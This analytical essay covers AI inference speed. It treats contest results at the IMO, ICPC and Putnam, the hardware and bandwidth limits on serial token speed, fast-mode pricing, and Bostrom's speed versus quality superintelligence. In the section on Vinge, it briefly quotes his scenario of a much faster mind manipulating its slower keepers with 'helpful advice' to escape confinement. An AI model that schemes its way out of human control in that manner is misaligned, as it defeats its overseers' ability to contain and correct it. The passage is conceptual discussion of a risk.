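Over a 360,000-fold range of compute, each tenfold increase added between four and five percentage points, which is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic axis. Run time alone is a poor measure of compute, because it also depends on the number of chips. A budget of 500 TPU-days takes two and a half days on 200 chips, and would fit into a 4.5-hour session on about 2,700 if the work divided perfectly. It probably wouldn't, because each round of practice builds on what the network learned in earlier rounds.

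In 2025 two companies reported gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) within the students' time limit. Google DeepMind's advanced version of Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems perfectly, for 35 points. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it worked in ordinary language from the official problem statements and finished within the 4.5-hour limit. IMO coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students', but they did not examine the system that produced them.

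OpenAI also scored 35 but didn't enter the competition officially, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). In a statement reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model had worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medallists graded its proofs, according to *openai claiming gold medal results*, a forum discussion opened by Jiang (2025). The model produced no solution to the sixth problem. Five of the 630 students had perfect scores that year.

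The time for a hard problem had fallen from days to hours, a drop of at least tenfold. It is unclear how much of this came from needing less computation. Luong and Lockhart don't give the number of solutions that Deep Think explored in parallel or the compute it used. According to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, OpenAI raised the compute its model used during the test so that it could explore many lines of reasoning. Google also gave its system a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on how to approach the IMO, so better preparation explains part of the gain.

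The 2026 olympiad took place in Shanghai, where seven of 666 contestants scored perfectly. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, claimed perfect scores for their models too. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit solutions within a set time, but the newspaper doesn't say how long. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) states as fact that both systems were officially graded, while The Straits Times relies on the companies' statements.

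Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four models from other companies and reported 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul, agents based on Claude graded the answers.

| System | Score | Time | Graders | Tools | Compute |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 | Seconds to 3 days per problem | Gowers and Myers | Lean | No figure for the contest |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators | None | No figure |
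| OpenAI's model, 2025 | 35 | Two 4.5-hour sessions | Three former medallists | None | Increased, no figure |
| Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's models, 2026 | 42 (claimed) | Set limit, length not reported | IMO organisers, according to Xiaohongshu | Not reported | No figure |

Price can stand in for some of the missing compute figures. In *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, gave eight models the 2026 IMO problems with no tool except one for submitting a solution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 points for $3.23, Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20, and the open model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30, one point above the gold threshold, for 12 cents.

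Cline published no run times, but the price allows a rough estimate. At $20 per million output tokens, $3.23 buys about 160,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, Sol would generate these in about 54 minutes, or nine minutes per problem. Wei estimates that a top contestant takes about 100 minutes per IMO problem. If Cline paid more per token, Sol generated fewer tokens and took less time.

Both the scores and the prices make the models look better than they are. Cline made several attempts at each problem, reported the best score, and left the other attempts out of the prices. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the gold threshold by one point, so it might well miss it with only one attempt per problem. The graders were also language models. Sol's perfect score is more reliable than the other scores, because Cline reports that other groups reproduced it with different set-ups.

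### Programming contests

According to TechSpot, teams of three students at the ICPC World Finals share one computer and have five hours to solve twelve problems. The best of the 139 teams at the 2025 finals in Baku solved eleven. OpenAI's system solved all twelve, and an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten.

The programmer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of its ICPC entry. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote solutions, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, all correct on the first submission, and the experimental model solved the last and hardest on the ninth. The models could run their programs in an isolated environment but had no internet access. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system had the same five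 hours as the students and sent its solutions to an official ICPC judge. In these two accounts, OpenAI gives neither solving times nor the compute used.

*Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that Gemini solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours. Its total time of 677 minutes would have placed it second among the university teams. That total is longer than the five-hour contest because ICPC scoring adds up the time from the start of the contest to each accepted solution, plus penalties for rejected ones. The average is about 68 minutes per solved problem. Several agents proposed solutions, ran and tested them, and then improved them based on all the agents' attempts. The ICPC confirmed that the submitted programs were correct, but it did not examine the system or its compute.

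Within the first half hour, Gemini solved Problem C, which no student team solved. The task was to fill a set of reservoirs through connected ducts as quickly as possible. Each duct could be open, closed or partly open, so there were infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a priority value. For any given priorities, a standard method finds the best duct settings. A theorem from game theory then reduces the original problem to finding the priorities that constrain the flow most, which are easy to search for because the space of priorities is shaped like a bowl.

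Extra time helped less with the two problems that Gemini failed to solve. It had about two hours left after its tenth solution, and student teams solved both problems. Either Gemini lacked an idea that those problems needed, or its attempts had errors that further attempts didn't correct.

AI systems did less well at two other programming contests in 2025. According to a comment on a post by jonathanirvings at Codeforces, a competitive programming site, five people finished ahead of the best AI system at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The commenter also reports that one person finished ahead of OpenAI's model at the heuristic finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest site. The commenter suspects that ICPC problems suit AI systems unusually well.

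In AtCoder's heuristic contests, entrants write programs for optimisation problems that are too hard to solve perfectly, such as planning a good route, and the best score wins. Entrants can keep improving a program until time runs out, whereas at the ICPC they are finished with a problem once their program is correct. A fast system therefore has good reason to use its speed to make more attempts, but in 2025 that wasn't enough to beat the best person. The result resembles METR's finding that people overtake agents as budgets grow, though it comes from a single contest.

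### Equal time and equal compute

A five-hour limit gives a model and a team of three students equal time but not equal resources. The students can do at most 15 hours of thinking between them, while a company can run as many copies of its model as it has chips for. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, one copy writes 900,000 tokens in five hours and 1,000 copies write 900 million, but the results would list both runs as five hours.

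Several details suggest that the 2025 entries used this. Google describes several agents working on each problem. Another Codeforces commenter guesses that OpenAI ran a separate copy of its system on every problem, because the submission times were so close together. A third quotes a line from the announcements that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Both commenters are outsiders interpreting public information, so their comments are weak evidence, but OpenAI's use of two models to write solutions does confirm that it pursued more than one line of work.

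OpenAI made 20 submissions for twelve problems, and Gemini made 17 for its ten, according to one of the comments. The judge acts as a reliable checker, because entrants learn from each rejection that a program is wrong. But the systems could also write and test any number of programs before submitting one, so the number of attempts can't be inferred from the number of submissions.

One developer, AxiomMath, has published both times and token counts for AxiomProver, a system that writes Lean proofs. The figures are for the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The last column shows tokens divided by time.

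| Putnam problem | Minutes | Tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B3 | 43 | 2.9 million | 1,120 |
| B4 | 112 | 249,000 | 37 |
| B5 | 354 | 18 million | 850 |
| B6 | 494 | 21 million | 710 |

B4 took more than twice as long as B3 but used less than a tenth of the tokens. At 37 tokens a second, the model could have worked on B4 in a single chain at an ordinary speed, or in a few chains that often waited for Lean to check something. The rate for B5 equals about 17 chains running throughout at 50 tokens a second each. That number of chains would be too high if AxiomMath also counted tokens that the model read, since it can read much faster than it writes.

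Putnam contestants have three hours for all six B problems. AxiomProver took nearly six hours on B5 alone and more than eight on B6. Those times include writing complete formal proofs, which contestants do not have to do.

Whether a system uses its speed to finish early or to do more computation seems to depend mostly on the problem. Gemini finished eight ICPC problems in 45 minutes of a five-hour contest, and the token estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that it could finish the 2026 IMO in about an hour. On these problems, speed gave the user earlier answers. AlphaProof worked for three days and AxiomProver for eight hours on problems they had not solved with less computation. The extra computation led to solutions, which is consistent with systems using their speed to get better answers.

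The 2025 IMO results don't show how quickly the models worked, because "within the limit" could mean ten minutes or all the time allowed. A company could make the comparison informative by publishing the time each solution took, the number of tokens and the length of the longest chain. The longest chain sets the minimum time the same method would need, even with unlimited chips.

### Open problems in mathematics

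Open research problems have no set time limit, so the time a model takes is known only if its developer reports it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's Astra solved ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports a cost of under $2,000 for each problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's token prices. The earlier figure of $200 comes from a statement that appears to mean roughly $2,000 for all ten, so the cost of one solution is uncertain by a factor of up to ten.

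Even so, the figures give a rough idea of the time. At $20 per million output tokens, $2,000 buys 100 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra's standard speed is a little under 40 tokens a second, so a single chain of that length would take about a month. A $200 solution would contain at most 10 million tokens, which would take about three days in a single chain. If OpenAI ran many chains at once, the results could have arrived within hours at either price.

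The estimate leaves out failed attempts at other problems, and Willison notes that OpenAI did not say how many there were. If the model solved one problem in five, a user who tried problems one at a time would wait, on average, five times the length of a run for each solution. Epoch AI's Erdős test produced two solutions from 68 attempts of up to 72 hours each. Run one after another, those attempts would take up to 102 days per solution, though all 68 could run in parallel in three days.

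Machine and human times are harder to compare on open problems than in a contest. A machine's few days are the time one solver spent working, while a profession's ten years are the time the problem went unsolved. Few people may have tried it in those years, and some of them only for an afternoon.

Developers' reports of spending also leave out details needed for a comparison. Willison mentions a project in which Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. The model was prompted to ignore easy targets and look for hard findings. Spending that much almost requires running chains in parallel. Even at $100 per million tokens, $100,000 buys a billion tokens, and a single chain writing 50 tokens a second would need more than seven months to produce them.

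Verification can add human time to all of these figures. OpenAI published Lean versions with its ten results, but, as with the Erdős problems, people must still check the formal statements and sometimes write them. At the 2024 IMO, experts could not translate one of the combinatorics problems into Lean in a whole day, which was longer than the students had for the entire contest. Google's automatic translator correctly translated three of that year's problems, and 60% of a separate set of 50 representative IMO problems on the first attempt.

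## Faster chips and what they buy in answer quality

A company can run more attempts before a deadline by renting more chips, but it can fit a longer chain of reasoning into the same time only by generating each token faster. OpenAI's standard services for its best models run at roughly 40 to 55 tokens a second, and its fastest service reaches 750. A user can use the extra speed to shorten the wait or to let the model think more.

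### What limits serial speed

A chip has to read a large amount of data for each token it writes. Part of this is intermediate data about every earlier token, which grows with the chain, as *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains. The chip reads this stored context along with the model's active weights, which are the parameters it uses for that token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time.) Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so

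serial speed ≤ memory bandwidth / (bytes of active weights + bytes of stored context)

*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) tests a model with 1.48 billion parameters, which take up 2.96 gigabytes at two bytes each. The graphics card reads 936 gigabytes a second, so it can read the whole model about 316 times a second. It processed at most 200 samples a second, or 63% of that limit.

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, which would allow at most 24 tokens a second if the model fitted into its memory. Eight H100s can each hold and read an eighth of the model, which raises the limit to 191 tokens a second.

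By this reasoning, 100 chips would write 2,400 tokens a second. They can't, because the chips have to combine their partial results several times in every layer, and this takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, estimates the time per token, ignoring stored context, as

time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × 2 µs × (√chips − 1) + bytes of weights / (chips × bandwidth)

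The table applies this to Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and needs four exchanges in each.

| Chips | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

The speed peaks at about 26 chips, where exchanging results takes more time than reading the weights. Erdil concludes that communication delays limit large installations more than memory bandwidth does. The formula is crude, but it fits the data he cites from 2024, when the fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens a second. Some models run two parts of each layer at the same time, which can halve the number of exchanges. By the same formula, halving them would raise the maximum speed for a model of this size to about 360 tokens a second.

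Larger models are slower. Erdil finds that, as a rule of thumb, the shortest possible time per token grows with the square root of the number of parameters. Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Making a model four times as large therefore roughly halves its serial speed on the same hardware, and the larger model has to make more progress per token to compensate.

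### Batching, long chains and speculative decoding

Reading the weights for a single chain leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Operators use that capacity by batching, the sharing of each read among many chains described in the first section. In Erdil's simplest case, the number of chains that can share a read without slowing down is

bytes per parameter × operations per second / (2 × memory bandwidth)

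With two bytes per parameter, a chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second and reads 3.35 terabytes a second can in theory run about 300 chains at once before they slow down. In practice they slow down sooner, because chains share the weights but not the stored context, and because the data that the chips exchange grows with the number of chains.

Suppose the 140-gigabyte model stores 0.3 gigabytes for every 1,000 tokens of context. The table gives the bandwidth limit on eight H100s, leaving out the time the chips take to exchange data.

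| Chains at once | Context per chain | Data read per pass | Tokens per second, each chain | Tokens per second, all chains |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 tokens | 140.3 GB | 191 | 191 |
| 10 | 1,000 tokens | 143 GB | 187 | 1,870 |
| 1 | 100,000 tokens | 170 GB | 158 | 158 |
| 10 | 100,000 tokens | 440 GB | 61 | 610 |

With short contexts, batching makes tokens almost ten times cheaper to produce and barely slows each chain. With long contexts, it makes them only about four times cheaper and slows each chain to well under half the speed it would run at alone. Long chains of thought are therefore slower and more expensive to serve. GPT-6 Astra's pricing partly reflects this, since OpenAI charges 1.5 times the usual output rate when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

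Developers can reduce the amount of data a model has to read by storing less about each token. DeepSeek-V3 keeps a compressed record of each token, which greatly reduces the data to read but, according to Erdil, requires about four times as much arithmetic for attention.

Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic capacity to speed up a single chain of reasoning. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes little longer than producing one token. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then adds a token of its own. The rule for accepting guesses leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged, so the answers are no worse.

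Suppose the small model guesses four tokens, and the large model has an 80% chance of accepting each one if it accepted those before it. Each pass then yields an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ tokens, or about 3.4. If guessing makes each pass take a fifth longer, the chain runs about 2.8 times as fast. The gain is larger for predictable text, such as standard program code, than for steps the small model can't predict. It shrinks when the chip is already full of other chains, because little arithmetic capacity is left for checking the guesses.

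### Hardware for fast single chains

Some companies build chips that avoid the memory bottleneck by keeping the weights next to the arithmetic units. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, explains that Cerebras divides a large model's layers among several wafers and passes each token through them in turn. The 140-gigabyte model would need at least four wafers. A single chain uses only one wafer at a time, so the operator needs other chains to keep the rest busy.

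Groq also keeps weights in on-chip memory, but each chip holds very little, so a large model has to run across many of them. In December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license to Groq's technology and hire Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross.

Another approach combines several kinds of chip. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* that the cloud company Gimlet runs some phases of a model's work on ordinary graphics processors and others on Cerebras wafers. Gimlet plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras capacity and hopes to reach 3,000 tokens a second.

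OpenAI has made a much larger commitment. In January 2026 Cerebras (2026) announced an agreement to install 750 megawatts of its systems for OpenAI's customers. TechInformed reports that the capacity will arrive in stages through 2028. The companies did not disclose the terms, but The Wall Street Journal put the value at around $10 billion and Reuters put it above that. Cerebras later said in an announcement with Oracle that its service would reach Oracle's cloud in 2027.

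OpenAI's first model on such hardware was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI debuts Codex-Spark powered by Cerebras infra*, OpenAI released it in February 2026 as a smaller relative of GPT-5.3-Codex for quick code edits. GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's most capable model, followed six months later.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Under 40 | Implied by its Ultrafast speed |
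| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | About 54 | Implied by OpenAI's claims for Ultrafast |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 68 | Implied by Cerebras's comparison |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | About 150 | Implied by Cerebras's comparison |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 | Press report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Up to 750 | OpenAI's claim |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Over 1,000 | Press report |

Cerebras compared its own speed with third-party measurements by Artificial Analysis for the two Claude models. The "up to" figures are maximum speeds, so a long chain of reasoning may run more slowly.

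### The price of a faster chain

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell smaller increases in speed, up to about 2.5-fold. Willison (2026) dates Anthropic's first fast mode, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 7 February 2026. It cost six times the standard rate, apart from a half-price introductory offer. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes Anthropic's prices for the later model at only twice the standard rate. OpenAI charges the same premium for its Fast mode, which it called Priority processing until 30 July 2026, according to its *Fast mode for API Customers*.

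| Model | Standard price per million output tokens | Fast price | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $150 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25 | $50 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $100 | 2 |

In November 2026, Anthropic charged $40 per million output tokens for the fast mode of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's fast modes run the same model with a different configuration, so the answers should be equally good. Anthropic notes that they generate tokens faster but don't shorten the wait for the first one, so a user who submits a very long document and wants a one-line reply would gain little.

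The value of the premium depends on whether someone is waiting for the answer. If Opus 4.8 writes 150 tokens a second in fast mode, its standard speed should be about 60. A chain of 200,000 tokens then takes 56 minutes and costs $5 at standard speed, or takes 22 minutes and costs $10 in fast mode. The user pays $5 more to save about 33 minutes, or $9 per hour saved. At the old sixfold premium and the same speeds, each hour saved would have cost $45. Both are well below the $150 an hour that the expert in the earlier examples costs, so fast mode can pay for itself if such an expert has nothing else to do while waiting. It isn't worth the premium for a job that runs overnight.

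### Converting speed into accuracy

If accuracy rises in a straight line on a logarithmic token axis, a user who waits as long as before gains

gain in accuracy = b × log₁₀(r)

where r is how many times faster the new chip is and b is the gain from ten times as many tokens. The table uses the slopes that McFadyen and colleagues measured, including the 11.7 points on FrontierMath.

| Benchmark | 2.5 times faster | 10 times faster | 14 times faster |
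|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FrontierMath | +4.7 | +11.7 | +13.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +2.5 | +6.3 | +7.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| HealthBench | +0.04 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The user also pays for the extra tokens, so on a task where accuracy has plateaued, as on HealthBench, paying ten times as much brings almost no improvement.

These gains are closer to upper limits than to forecasts. The slopes have the weaknesses described earlier, such as the small FrontierMath sample and the credit for any correct submission. The token budgets also include text that the models read, and a chip's writing speed doesn't affect reading time in the same way. The calculation assumes that the chip stays ten times faster as the context grows and that the slope continues to the larger budget.

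The gain also depends on the model. In Sun and colleagues' tests on the AIME, higher effort helped GPT-5.6 Luna far more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a chip that allowed a higher effort setting without a longer wait would improve Luna's answers much more.

A faster chip improves the answer only when time is limited, because a slower chip could produce the same answer given longer. When money is the limit, paying for speed makes the answer worse because the same budget buys fewer tokens. For $10, GPT-6 Astra writes 100,000 tokens in Fast mode, 200,000 on the standard service and 400,000 on the half-price Batch service. At the FrontierMath slope of 3.5 points per doubling of tokens, it would score about 7 points higher on Batch than in Fast mode for the same money.

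### When the model has to wait for tools

Amdahl's law, which earlier gave the limit on dividing work among several workers, also applies to faster chips. If s is the share of a run spent waiting for tools or experiments, and a chip does the remaining work r times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / r)

| Share spent waiting | 2.5 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
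| 10% | 2.2 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

If a model spends 40% of a ten-hour run waiting for programs to finish, the run would still take four hours even if thinking were instant.

Cerebras's own tests show this effect. On GDPval, a set of tasks from professional work, Er reports that Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service at the same effort setting, with no loss of quality. That is well short of the 14-fold increase in token speed that OpenAI advertises. If token generation ran 14 times as fast throughout, the formula implies that about 12% of the original time went on work that the faster chip didn't speed up. That work would take up about two-thirds of the shortened run and would limit even an infinitely fast chip to about a ninefold speedup over the original.

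Waiting for tools also limits how much a faster chip can improve accuracy. If the model needs only more thinking between the same few tool calls, a tenfold faster chip still allows ten times as much thinking. But if it has to run a new test after each stretch of thinking, every round adds another wait. If 40% of the time is spent waiting, the chip allows only 2.2 times as many rounds in the same period. On the FrontierMath slope, that would add about 4 points instead of 11.7, and even infinitely fast thinking would add only about 4.7. Once the chip is ten times faster, speeding up the computers that run the tests would help more than speeding up the chip further.

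### Shorter waits or longer thinking

Most of the uses that companies describe for fast inference involve shorter waits. OpenAI suggests Ultrafast for finding the cause of a system failure, checking financial transactions, answering customers by voice and helping shoppers before they lose interest. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er says tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before he can turn to something else. According to TestingCatalog, Codex-Spark keeps its working style light by default.

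Anthropic's advice for its first fast mode was consistent with this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that the company recommended it for live debugging and quick code changes, and the standard mode for long autonomous runs. Extra tokens seem most likely to improve the results of long runs, but usually nobody is waiting for those runs to finish, and a premium on every token adds up.

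Cerebras likewise advertises time saved. In its test on Humanity's Last Exam, with both models at extra-high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol on Ultrafast answered all 2,500 questions in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes for comparable accuracy. The comparison mixes the effects of the chip and the model, since the two models may write different numbers of tokens per question. A test of whether faster chips improve answers would give one model the same amount of time on both services and compare the scores.

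There are also signs that buyers use the extra speed for more thinking. Andrew Feldman, the head of Cerebras, argues in the Oracle announcement that faster inference lets AI do more work, including checking its own results, without making users wait. This is a sales argument. If buyers were using the speed this way, the number of tokens per task would rise, but the announcements don't report whether customers' chains of thought get longer when they switch to a faster service.

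OpenAI says its staff often start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results the next morning, and that Ultrafast could allow several rounds in a working day. With three rounds a day instead of one, a team could revise its plan 15 times in a working week instead of five. Each experiment could then build on results from more of the previous ones, though the model's individual answers would be no better.

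## Speed and quality superintelligence: how to tell them apart

Whether a faster chip makes a model smarter or only faster depends on what "smarter" means. Bostrom discusses this in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*.

### Bostrom's three definitions

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The 14-fold speed gain of OpenAI's Ultrafast service would therefore be too small, even if the model could do everything a person can. He is less strict about "all". A very fast system that could do everything except dance a mazurka would still count, because he is interested in economically or strategically important abilities.

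His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation of a human brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage in which an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours for that emulation equal about four and a half years at human speed. At a million times human speed, an emulation does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

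To a mind running 10,000 times faster than a human one, the physical world would hardly seem to move. Bostrom imagines such a mind watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. That is a little too long, since a cup falls a metre in 0.45 seconds, or about 75 minutes of the fast mind's time. A one-day experiment would seem to take 27 years. Bostrom expects such minds to prefer digital work for this reason.

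A collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds, has to be vastly better than any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. Bostrom's example is MegaEarth, a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in 10 billion is a Newton or an Einstein, 700,000 of them would live there at once. Increasing our world's population by 50% would fall far short of the threshold.

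Bostrom defines quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the idea is murky and explains it with two comparisons. First, elephants and whales probably have brains with more raw computing power than ours, but they have no complex language and can hardly plan ahead. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Second, people with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes but think normally in most other ways. Recognising tunes must therefore take specialised circuitry as well as general brainpower, and there may be other talents that all humans lack.

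The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) objects that speed is hard to relate to any advance in a program's intelligence, because enough parallel hardware can always make a program faster. He thinks a large, well-indexed memory matters more. His premise about hardware holds for throughput but not for serial speed, which parallel hardware can raise only up to a point. Bostrom could accept much of the rest, since he also distinguishes speed from quality.

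### Direct and indirect reach

A system's direct reach is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building a better system. Bostrom argues that speed, collective and quality superintelligence all have the same indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. Humans have the same indirect reach too if we can eventually build any of them, though we would take longer.

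Their direct reach is harder to compare, and Bostrom doubts that there is a definite order. The comparison depends largely on how fast the speed superintelligence is and how good the quality superintelligence is. Other things being equal, he matches the forms to tasks roughly as follows.

| Form | Tasks that suit it |
|---|---|
| Speed | Long series of steps that have to run in order |
| Collective | Tasks that split into parallel parts, or need many skills and perspectives |
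| Quality | Problems that are in practice beyond the other two |

Human brains are poorly suited to the tasks in the first row. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so anything a brain does in under a second can't involve many more than a hundred sequential steps. For the last row, Bostrom asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could write a novel as good as *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He expects quality to matter most when the parts of a problem depend on one another in complicated ways and nobody can check the steps separately.

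*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's discussion of the chapter, argues that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective one can, at least as well, because it doesn't have to divide the work or spend time communicating. A group might still have an advantage if its members know different things and approach problems differently, but the reading group replies that a single fast mind could use different approaches at different times. This reply assumes that the fast mind can learn them all. At 1,000 times human speed, a four-year degree would take about a day and a half, provided the teaching materials were digital.

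### Vinge's fast dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a similar distinction two decades before Bostrom in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He called a human-equivalent mind running at a higher clock speed "weak superhumanity". He used "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster human mind, which he found hard to describe.

Vinge thought even the weak form would be impossible to confine. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the masters, and over several such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

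To show what speed alone doesn't provide, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Vinge clearly expects the answer to be no, though he allows that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it first. The example is persuasive because people can see what dogs fail to understand, but nobody can see the limits of human understanding in the same way.

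### A test with curves

*Superintelligence 5* suggests imagining a curve for each task that shows how performance rises with each kind of intelligence. The test below plots score against time. Neither Bostrom nor Vinge proposed this test, and it is only one way to make their distinction measurable.

Let Q(t) be the best score that a person or machine has reached after t hours on a task. Then

speed advantage of k: machine's Q(t) = person's Q(k × t), for every t

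quality advantage: machine's Q(t) > person's Q(s), for some t and every s

With k = 10, the machine does in one hour what takes a person ten. Because log(k × t) = log k + log t, a speed advantage shifts the whole curve left on a logarithmic time axis without changing its shape. A quality advantage raises the curve's maximum. The scores in this table are invented.

| Hours | Person | Ten times faster | Higher ceiling | Fast, lower ceiling |
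|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| 100 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 70 | 70 | 95 | 50 |

One measurement isn't enough to tell these machines apart. After an hour, the machine with the lower ceiling scores the same as the one that is only faster. After 100 hours, the faster machine and the one with the higher ceiling both score 70.

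A more useful measurement is the speed advantage at each score q:

k(q) = person's time to reach q / machine's time to reach q

For the machine that is only faster, k is 10 at every score a person can reach. For the machine with the higher ceiling, k rises from 1 at a score of 20 to 10 at a score of 70, and no amount of time gets a person above 70. If k rises with the score, that therefore suggests more than a speed advantage, even before anyone has found the human ceiling.

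The definition uses the best score so far because further work can make a result worse. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering jobs, some agents designing an aircraft kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

### Four hard cases

An emulated person running 1,000 times faster than a living one has only a speed advantage. A career of 40 years at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours of work, which the emulation finishes in 80 hours. After that it may reach results that no living person has time for, and an observer who saw only the scores might mistake this for a quality advantage. So "every s" in the definition has to include times longer than a human life. Otherwise any large enough speed-up would count as a quality advantage.

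A thousand ordinary experts can match one expert working 1,000 times as fast only if the work divides perfectly. If 5% of it has to run in sequence, Amdahl's law limits the gain to about 20-fold. The experts may also pool their knowledge and score higher on a test than any of them would alone. They would then have a quality advantage over one person on that test, but no advantage over another thousand experts. Bostrom avoids this ambiguity by measuring collective superintelligence against every existing cognitive system, including companies and academic fields.

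*OWE-Bench* reports a small test of this kind, with two runs instead of a thousand experts. An agent given half the time scored 9.7 points lower than one given all of it. Choosing the better of two half-length runs recovered only 4.0 of those points, and the two short runs did not beat the long one on any task. However, the short runs were independent, whereas experts would share their work.

The evidence for human groups is thinner. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the extra scientists would have added almost nothing. Another commenter replies that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If so, later scientists faced a harder task, and comparing the two periods is weak evidence of what a larger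 group can do.

Slowing down a chess engine tests the opposite case. At 70 million positions a second, an engine examines 4.2 billion in a minute. A person who looked at one a second without sleeping would need 133 years. Suppose the engine examines only seven a second. If it loses to a strong player, its earlier strength depended on speed. If it still wins with equal time, it gets more out of each position, but the player might catch up with hours or days for each move. The engine seems to have a higher ceiling only if the player still loses with that extra time.

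Positions are also an imperfect measure of speed, because some programs, such as AlphaZero, do far more computation on each one than others do.

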